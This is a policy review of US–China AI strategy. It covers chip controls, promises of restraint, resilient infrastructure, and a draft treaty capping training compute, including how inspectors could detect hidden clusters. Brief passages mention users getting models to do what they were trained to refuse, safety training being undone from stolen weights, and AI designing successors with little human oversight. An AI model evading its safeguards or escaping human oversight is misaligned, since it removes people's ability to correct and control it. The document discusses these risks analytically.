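Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that if democracies lead, they will "have a shot" at making transformative AI safe. They think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and so cause accidents. A lead would also give democracies time to pause. A leader that is a year ahead of a rival moving at the same speed can stop for a year without losing first place. If chip controls make the rival 2.7 times slower, the leader can stop for 32 months. The leader cannot count on any of this time if the rival can steal its model weights.

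One objection to controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. CNAS warns that relying on them too heavily could alienate allies and lead to supply chains beyond American control, and notes that China has put close to $100 billion into chips through a state fund. Stanford HAI describes Huawei's share of world compute as small but growing. But China set up the fund in 2014, before any of these controls, so it would probably have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Controls have made the effort more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Controls therefore make most sense if an intelligence explosion is only a few years away, because if it takes decades, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chips for a temporary gain.

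Denying a rival chips and model weights can also make it more fearful. A government that cannot buy the technology it needs to compete may look for ways to steal it or to sabotage its rival's work. The CNAS report that advises Washington to keep American technology from aiding China's AI also advises it to prepare to copy or steal a Chinese AGI. Chinese officials could reach the same conclusion about an American AGI.

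The other objection is that the leader may use its margin to go faster. Because American companies also race each other, a two-year national lead may leave each of them only weeks ahead of the next. Delay also costs money, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about $550 million over its life. A company that paused training could still earn money by running its existing models, but it might lose customers to a competitor that carried on.

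Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground on their rivals without speeding up AI overall. Yet their main domestic proposals are faster permits and grid connections, which would add to the world's compute unless other countries built less. The Commerce Department justifies its November rule on the grounds that rivals could use advanced AI for weapons, espionage and disinformation. Controls can help prevent this even if American developers spend none of the time they gain on safety.

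A lead makes caution easier, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because a developer far ahead has less reason to hurry. But a government that wanted its companies to use a lead to work on safety would probably have to require it of all of them at once, for example by setting tests that a model must pass before its developer trains a successor.

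## Reassuring rivals and making AI systems able to survive an attack

Controls on chips and model weights may preserve a country's lead in AI, but they also give rival states more to fear. The leading country could reduce that fear without waiting for other states to agree. It could credibly commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. It could also build AI projects, armed forces and public services able to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by launching one.

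### What a state would promise

Patell and Guest examine restraint as a strategy for the United States. They call the outcome that rivals fear "trampling", meaning that a dominant United States uses its AI to threaten another country's existence. Restraint would not require the United States to slow down or share its technology. The United States could even gain a decisive strategic advantage, as long as its rivals believed it would not trample them.

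Proponents argue that reassuring China would benefit the United States by making war less likely, since a war with a near-equal would be very costly even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

The promise would also have to cover what the government could obtain from private companies. Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, treated the company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

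### Four ways to back a promise

A promise that costs nothing proves little, because a government planning aggression would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore turn to costly signals, which the political scientist Kai Quek has sorted into four kinds:

- Tying hands. The state pays a price only if it breaks its word. A president could promise publicly to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose face at home and abroad by breaking the promise.
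- Sunk costs. The state pays now, whatever it does later. It could spend heavily on research into making AI systems reliably follow written principles, including respect for sovereignty.
- Instalment costs. The state pays later, whatever it does. An example would be a commitment to fund the same research every year.
- Reducible costs. The state pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its promise. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it trampled a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

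Sunk and instalment costs work badly as reassurance here, because an aggressive American government would be willing to pay them too, so rivals could not tell which kind of government was in power. Suppose a rival's preventive war would do 20 units of damage to the United States, and an aggressive government would gain 50 by dominating its rivals. A restrained government would pay up to 20 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 70, because the signal would also protect its chance of gaining the 50.

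Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because they change what an aggressive government would choose to do. In the example, any penalty above 50 would make trampling unprofitable, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

### Why dominance undermines promises

The penalty might stop working as a deterrent just when the rival needed it. If AI raised the gain from trampling the rival from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 would no longer outweigh it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other governments thought of it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It is a form of the commitment problem that can lead declining states to attack.

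Deposits have the same weakness, since a sum that is enormous today could be trivial in an economy transformed by AI. The paper suggests, more speculatively, depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could also attack the day after. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take its chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the moment it attacked, before the host could destroy them.

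The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A sincere president leaves office, and officials who never expected total dominance may find it tempting once they have it. A rival therefore has to judge future governments as well as the current one.

Institutions could make it harder for a government to launch a first strike if it changed its mind. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and tightening the rules for reporting covert operations to it. The wording of such laws would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict partly as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Some reforms could also backfire, because new rules for secret AI weapons would give rivals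 reason to think such weapons were close.

### Taking the option away

A stronger kind of commitment, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make trampling difficult or impossible, so a rival would not have to trust anyone's intentions. Developers could build AI that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to use them even when its own government asked. They could add respect for sovereignty to the model specifications they already write, which set out how a model should behave.

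This is far beyond what developers can do reliably today. Users still get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone with the model weights can cheaply undo the training. A rival would also need to know that there was no secret model without the guarantee. Even an AI that did only ordinary science might invent something that an army could use for trampling. And because each model helps to build the next, the guarantee would have to pass to each new model without anyone being able to remove it. A guarantee that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, since people may need to change the goals of an AI that misbehaves.

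*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using the chips that run AI to enforce guarantees between states. A broad guarantee would keep the balance of power between major states roughly as it is. A narrower one would let the balance shift but prevent any state's AI from threatening other states' sovereignty, particularly by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leading state would find the narrower guarantee easier to accept because it could keep its economic gains. However, the necessary hardware may take several years to develop.

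Weapons could also be built with limits on their use. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that could be used only for defence. A missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location. A weapon that fired only in self-defence would need a way to determine who had started the war, and both sides would have reason to feed it false information. Neither kind would reassure a rival much if the rest of the arsenal had no such limits.

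Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, in which a detected first strike would lock or destroy some of the attacker's own military systems. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The comparison is imperfect because states stronger than Iran could enforce those sanctions, while nobody could enforce a punishment on a dominant United States. An automatic system wouldn't need other states to enforce it, but a false alarm could disable the defences of a country that had done nothing wrong.

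### How much reassurance a rival needs

None of these measures would completely reassure a rival that was certain the United States would become dominant and would want to trample it. Patell and Guest think a credible commitment would be difficult in that case, though perhaps possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the case they consider more realistic, in which the rival is unsure.

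A model in their appendices helps explain the difference. A rival that attacks now loses *c*. If it waits, there is a chance *p* that the United States tramples it, in which case it would lose *V*. It does better to wait if *p* is below *c/V*, which is 10% if *c* is 10 and *V* is 100.

If American dominance is certain, the rival must therefore believe that the chance of the United States abusing its position is below 10%. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that dominance is technically possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States achieves it. The chance of American dominance is then 25%, and the rival can tolerate a 40% chance that a dominant United States would abuse its position. The rival needs still less reassurance if it expects to catch up later, because the United States then has to keep its promise for only a few years.

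Racing makes it harder to reassure a rival. If an all-out American effort raised the rival's estimate of the chance of US dominance from 25% to 80%, the chance of abuse that the rival would tolerate would fall from 40% to 12.5%. A state can race and show restraint at the same time, but the closer it seems to dominance, the more convincing its promises have to be.

A rival would also listen to what Americans tell each other. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, by the American think tank SCSP, lists "U.S. domination" among its objectives and recommends "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project. RAND's more cautious "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends spending money now to keep American options open. It includes work on AI safety and on technology to verify possible agreements, but part of its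 purpose is to "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage". A government that wants to keep its options open has a reason to avoid the binding commitments that would most reassure its rivals.

### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, depends less on trust. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

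In the 1950s RAND warned that deterring a general war required an "invulnerable power to retaliate", and that the United States did not have one. A well-planned surprise attack could have prevented it from striking back on any large scale. Much of its nuclear force consisted of bombers on airfields, so a president who received a warning might have had to order them into action at once or risk losing them. From the early 1960s, missiles in submarines and hardened silos relieved that pressure, because enough of them would survive an attack for a president to find out what had happened before deciding what to do. The Soviet Union also had less to gain by striking first.

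Rideout would apply this approach to the AI industry and add new defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. According to an anonymous review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the plan includes hardened infrastructure, spare capacity, dispersed facilities and protection for key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help develop countermeasures quickly, and a new intelligence centre would monitor rivals' AI and look for destabilising military uses.

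Resilience deters by denial, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed. The model above assumes that attacking is certain to save the rival from being trampled. If the attack has only a chance *s* of doing so, it is worthwhile only when *s* × *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. Cutting *s* from 100% to 25% would raise the chance of being trampled that the rival would tolerate before attacking from 10% to 40%. The United States could reduce *s* without limiting its research or threatening anyone.

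The *Analytical Evaluation Report* doubts that Rideout would be as cheap as its supporters suggest, because duplicate sites and protective engineering use money, staff and compute that could otherwise go into research. The cost would be easier to justify if the same measures also protected against accidents, criminals and natural disasters.

### Resilience beyond the data centre

Mazarr combines resilience with restraint in an alternative to MAIM that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

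- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
- Intelligence agencies follow rivals' progress and watch for misuse and loss of control.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society as a whole prepares for attacks and accidents involving AI.

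Mazarr considers the last part the most important. It includes defended and dispersed AI sites, much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans and practice in running services at reduced capacity. He expects the main danger to be a growing series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist's new pathogen, an attack on critical infrastructure or a model that causes harm on its own. Few of these would come from another great power, so threatening China's data centres would do little to prevent them.

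The United States still has a lot of this work to do. In *Load-Bearing* (December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned that American critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could protect it against the risks.

This kind of resilience could also make governments less afraid of coming second. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that long-run success depends on the benefit left after subtracting losses from accidents and disruption. Suppose the first country to deploy advanced AI gains 100 units of benefit a year but loses 40 to such incidents. A second country starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 10. Its total net benefit matches the first country's six years after the first country began. A government that expected this would have less reason to rush or attack, but only if it also believed that the first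 country would not use those six years to become dominant.

### Whether resilience calms a crisis or shelters a bid for dominance

MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes a related objection to Rideout, arguing that Beijing might interpret hardening as preparation for a breakout. The danger would be greatest during construction of the defences, because a rival might attack while it still could.

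How much a state's resilience alarms its rivals depends on what it protects. Better cybersecurity for hospitals and power grids would do little to help a country dominate others. The same is true of protecting nuclear command networks, which would let leaders wait before responding to a warning. A heavily fortified training cluster is much more ambiguous, because it protects the project that the rival fears.

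China's own resilience would reassure it most. If Chinese leaders were confident that their nuclear forces would survive whatever American AI could do, they could refuse the worst demands, so being trampled might mean a loss of 30 instead of 100. If war meant a loss of 10, they could then tolerate a 33% chance of being trampled before preferring war, instead of 10%. The United States can't build this confidence for China, but it could avoid undermining it, for example by not trying to track every Chinese submarine.

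The Cold War model is also incomplete, because a surviving data centre only lets its owner continue research, whereas a surviving submarine could destroy the attacker's cities. If the loser of an AGI race has no second strike, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes, a country could survive every attack on its data centres and still lose to a rival that reached superintelligence first.

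Mazarr's answer relies on his expectation of gradual progress. He also wants countries to keep the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, including existing weapons. His answer is convincing if progress is slow enough for countermeasures to keep up. Suppose each countermeasure takes a year to develop and the defender can work on several at once. If a rival fields a new AI-enabled weapon every six months, two weapons will lack a countermeasure at any time, and if it fields one every month, twelve will.

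Rideout also needs good intelligence. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that RAND's researchers contradict themselves by criticising MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, while relying on a new agency to spot dangerous uses of AI early. Spotting dangerous uses is often easier than judging how close a rival is to AGI, because a new drone or missile needs factories and tests that spies can observe. A new cyberweapon does not, so the objection holds for the kind of weapon that an intelligence explosion might produce first.

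### Reassurance compared with threats

MAIM, restraint and resilience place their demands on different governments and fail in different ways.

| | MAIM | Restraint | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | States that are behind prepare sabotage, and the leader leaves its projects exposed | The leader | Each state, for itself |
| Who must believe what | The leader must expect sabotage and expect it to work | The rival must expect the leader to keep its promise once dominant | A possible attacker must expect to fail, and must see the protection as defensive |
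| What happens if the belief is wrong | A leader that doubts the threat races and may suffer an attack | A rival that trusts too much may lose its independence | An attacker that underestimates the defences may start a war for little gain |
| What happens if a state is too fearful | It attacks a harmless project | It rejects a sincere promise and starts a needless war | It attacks before the defences are finished |

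MAIM works only if sabotage would be worthwhile against a state bidding for dominance, so *s* × *p* × *V* has to exceed *c* and the leader has to know it. Restraint lowers *p* and resilience lowers *s*, so both make sabotage less attractive. A government therefore can't fully adopt MAIM and Rideout for the same data centres, because MAIM requires leaving them exposed and Rideout requires protecting them. Restraint fits better with MAIM, because a rival that half-believed an American promise could hold off on sabotage while keeping its plans ready.

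A government that wrongly trusts a rival's promise of restraint may discover its mistake only when it is too late to act. Such mistakes are less dangerous once a country's AI systems can survive an attack, because a country that has lost little has time to find out who was responsible and choose a limited response. Until those defences are complete, governments would have to rely more on promises and diplomacy.

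Some fears would remain even if every promise was sincere and every defence worked. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned. A promise to respect other states' interests does not show that the state can control its AI, and a hardened data centre would make a runaway project harder for outsiders to stop.

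## Agreed limits on AI development and how they could be checked

A state could keep every promise of restraint and still build an AI it could not control. An agreed limit would deal with this danger directly, because every state that signed would have to stop short of the same point and let others check that it had. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025).

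### What the MIRI treaty would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from advancing towards superintelligence but let people keep using existing systems. The main limits would cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only listed techniques |
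| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

The proposed limit on training compute is lower than what developers had already used by 2024. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous.

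Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research on training AI on chips spread across different locations, and the design of better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

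The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

The draft controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of old ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably could not contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well. METR has found that AI helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that models are close to that point or already past it.

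### What would happen to states that refused

States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, and might face sanctions. If there was credible evidence that any state was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take "Protective Actions" against it. These would include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. That member would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger was over, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

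Like MAIM, this relies on the threat of sabotage, but the treaty's members would have agreed in advance to the red lines and the penalty for crossing them, and inspectors would provide much of the evidence. A state that never signed would not have agreed to these terms and would probably treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but many lawyers would not extend that right to a threat that might be years away.

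The draft treaty also has a gap in its checks on the two strongest members. Its Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, must agree unanimously to any "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The council reviews Protective Actions only afterwards, so a dispute between the two countries could go straight from a blocked inspection to sabotage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that a treaty could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. That would put pressure on a state to admit inspectors, but if it still refused, the other side would not learn what the site contained.

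### A looser limit

*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences for training from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. The prohibition would interfere with far fewer companies than MIRI's because its limit is a thousand times higher.

A limit that covered only very large training runs would be easier to check than a lower one. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that finishing a 10²⁷ FLOP run within two years would take about 20,000 H100s. These would draw 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes, and satellites can readily find sites above about 10 megawatts. A 10²⁴ FLOP run over the same period needs only two eight-chip servers.

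However, models below the higher limit may already be dangerous. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed by two-thirds every year, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in a little over six years what 10²⁷ achieves today. Inspectors would then have to look for tiny clusters after all.

Governments could instead limit only automated AI research. Companies could still train and sell models, but could not use thousands of copies of a model to develop its successors. This would restrict the intelligence explosion and little else. But inspectors would have to know what running models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify than whether someone is training a new model.

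### Verification step by step

Verifying a limit on training would take five steps:

1. States declare their chips. Under the MIRI draft, each would register the location, type and serial numbers of its large clusters within 120 days, and update the register every 90 days. This needs no new technology. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites under the 1991 START treaty.
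2. Inspectors count the chips. They can check serial numbers and, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, compare a site's power use with what the declared chips should draw. They can also follow new chips from the few factories that make them. Current methods are adequate, although chips that showed signs of tampering would help.
3. Inspectors monitor the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Rival states have yet to try anything similar at AI data centres.
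4. Inspectors check what the chips are computing, without learning commercial or military secrets. The methods for this are mostly still at the research stage.
5. Governments search for undeclared sites. They can find large ones, but small or well-hidden ones remain a problem.

For the fourth step, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on a small cluster that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched the saved copies. If a developer had faked 5% of the record, repeating 60 stretches would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. The cluster could report only whether the results matched, so inspectors would never see the model. Power measurements would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing at the site.

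Each side also has to trust the checking equipment, which could contain a hidden back door. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a way to record a cluster's network traffic without processors that both sides trust, but the design is only a schematic. Training runs could also require cryptographic approval from several parties before they start, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype of this exists.

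Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around both security features in chips and separate monitoring devices until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are ready sooner, but their value depends on how loyal a project's staff are. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off the chips at any site that inspectors could not yet verify.

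### Finding hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement that relies on controlling chips. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. Smaller sites use the same sort of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

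Sales records help limit what a state could hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would exceed MIRI's limit in under three hours and the looser limit in about four months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the possibility of hiding clusters in the sea, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the necessary scale.

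Electricity use could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Only about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and very few have such steady demand. In British Columbia, the electricity company BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power customers paid for, which revealed cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each drawing roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro eventually cut the thefts by more than 80%.

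A developer could also split a run between many small clusters, but this makes discovery more likely. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would need about 1,250 clusters of 16 chips. If each had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all stayed hidden would be less than one in 250,000. Ten clusters could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two years and would have a 90% chance of all staying hidden.

Clusters that share an electricity meter with a large factory or office would be harder to find. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios inspectors would have to visit about 30,000 sites a year, similar to the number of workplace safety inspections in the United States. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country per year, so each government would have to do nearly all the searching of its own territory itself. That could work against a company evading its own government, but it would work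 badly against a government with a secret project, because that government could falsify the electricity records.

### The comparison with nuclear arms control

| | Nuclear agreements | An AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Missiles, bombers, warheads and nuclear material | Chips, which can do more as algorithms improve |
| How long cheating takes | About a year for Iran to produce enough uranium for one bomb, under the 2015 deal | Hours to months to exceed a training limit, and an unknown time to reach superintelligence |
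| What inspection can reveal | Numbers, locations and some technical details of weapons | The same kind of information about data centres, and possibly model weights, algorithms and users' data |

Cheating on the MIRI treaty could be quick because the treaty would leave existing chips in use. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI. If states instead destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild.

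The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but that the same information may help its rival to attack it. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, both will keep arming even though they would prefer a deal. One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which feared after the 1991 Gulf War that the United States would use what weapons inspectors learned against it.

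The dilemma could be worse for AI. Inspectors who learned how a data centre's power and cooling worked would also learn how to disable it. Scher and colleagues argue that moving chips into a few known sites would deter cheating by making the chips easier to disable. But a government that already feared sabotage would see that vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

For some nuclear treaties, inspection from outside was enough. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray trucks leaving a former missile plant, but they could not enter the plant. Measurements taken outside a data centre reveal much less about what its chips are doing. This makes private methods of checking computations very important, because they could reassure one side without revealing the other's secrets.

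### Whether a treaty could hold back algorithms

Inspectors who count chips cannot tell whether someone has thought of a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. They also accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop alternatives to today's methods, and the treaty would not monitor clusters of 16 or fewer H100 chips.

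Scher and colleagues reply that governments can watch people instead. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Most of these people would obey the law, and members of the agreement would offer whistleblowers asylum. Inspectors who examined medium-sized training runs might also notice unfamiliar methods.

These measures would slow progress but probably not stop it. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms would become 50% more efficient each year under a treaty like MIRI's, while Scher and colleagues take a threefold annual gain from past trends. At the slower rate, a tenfold gain would take almost six years instead of two. After 20 years, the total gain would be about 3,300-fold. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in five hours. The treaty could plausibly hold for several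 years, but a halt lasting decades would need much tighter control of hardware or research.

Watching researchers will also become less effective as AI does more of the research. A secret government project might need only a few trusted staff and many copies of an existing model.

### Whether rivals would accept limits

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. If verification worked, a treaty would address that worry by making each side's halt depend on the other's. The sacrifices would still be unequal. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, so Washington would agree only if it feared losing control of AI more than it valued that lead. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and propose starting with confidence-building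 measures.

Diplomacy in 2026 has begun at about that level. After Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI, their negotiators discussed the subject during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue".

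In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. The day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

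Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has announced anything that would limit training or let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

An incident channel can still be a first step toward agreed limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, though they did not limit their missiles until 1972. They left underground tests out of the 1963 ban because these were hard to detect. A first AI agreement could likewise cover only the largest training runs and leave out smaller ones until governments had better ways to check them.
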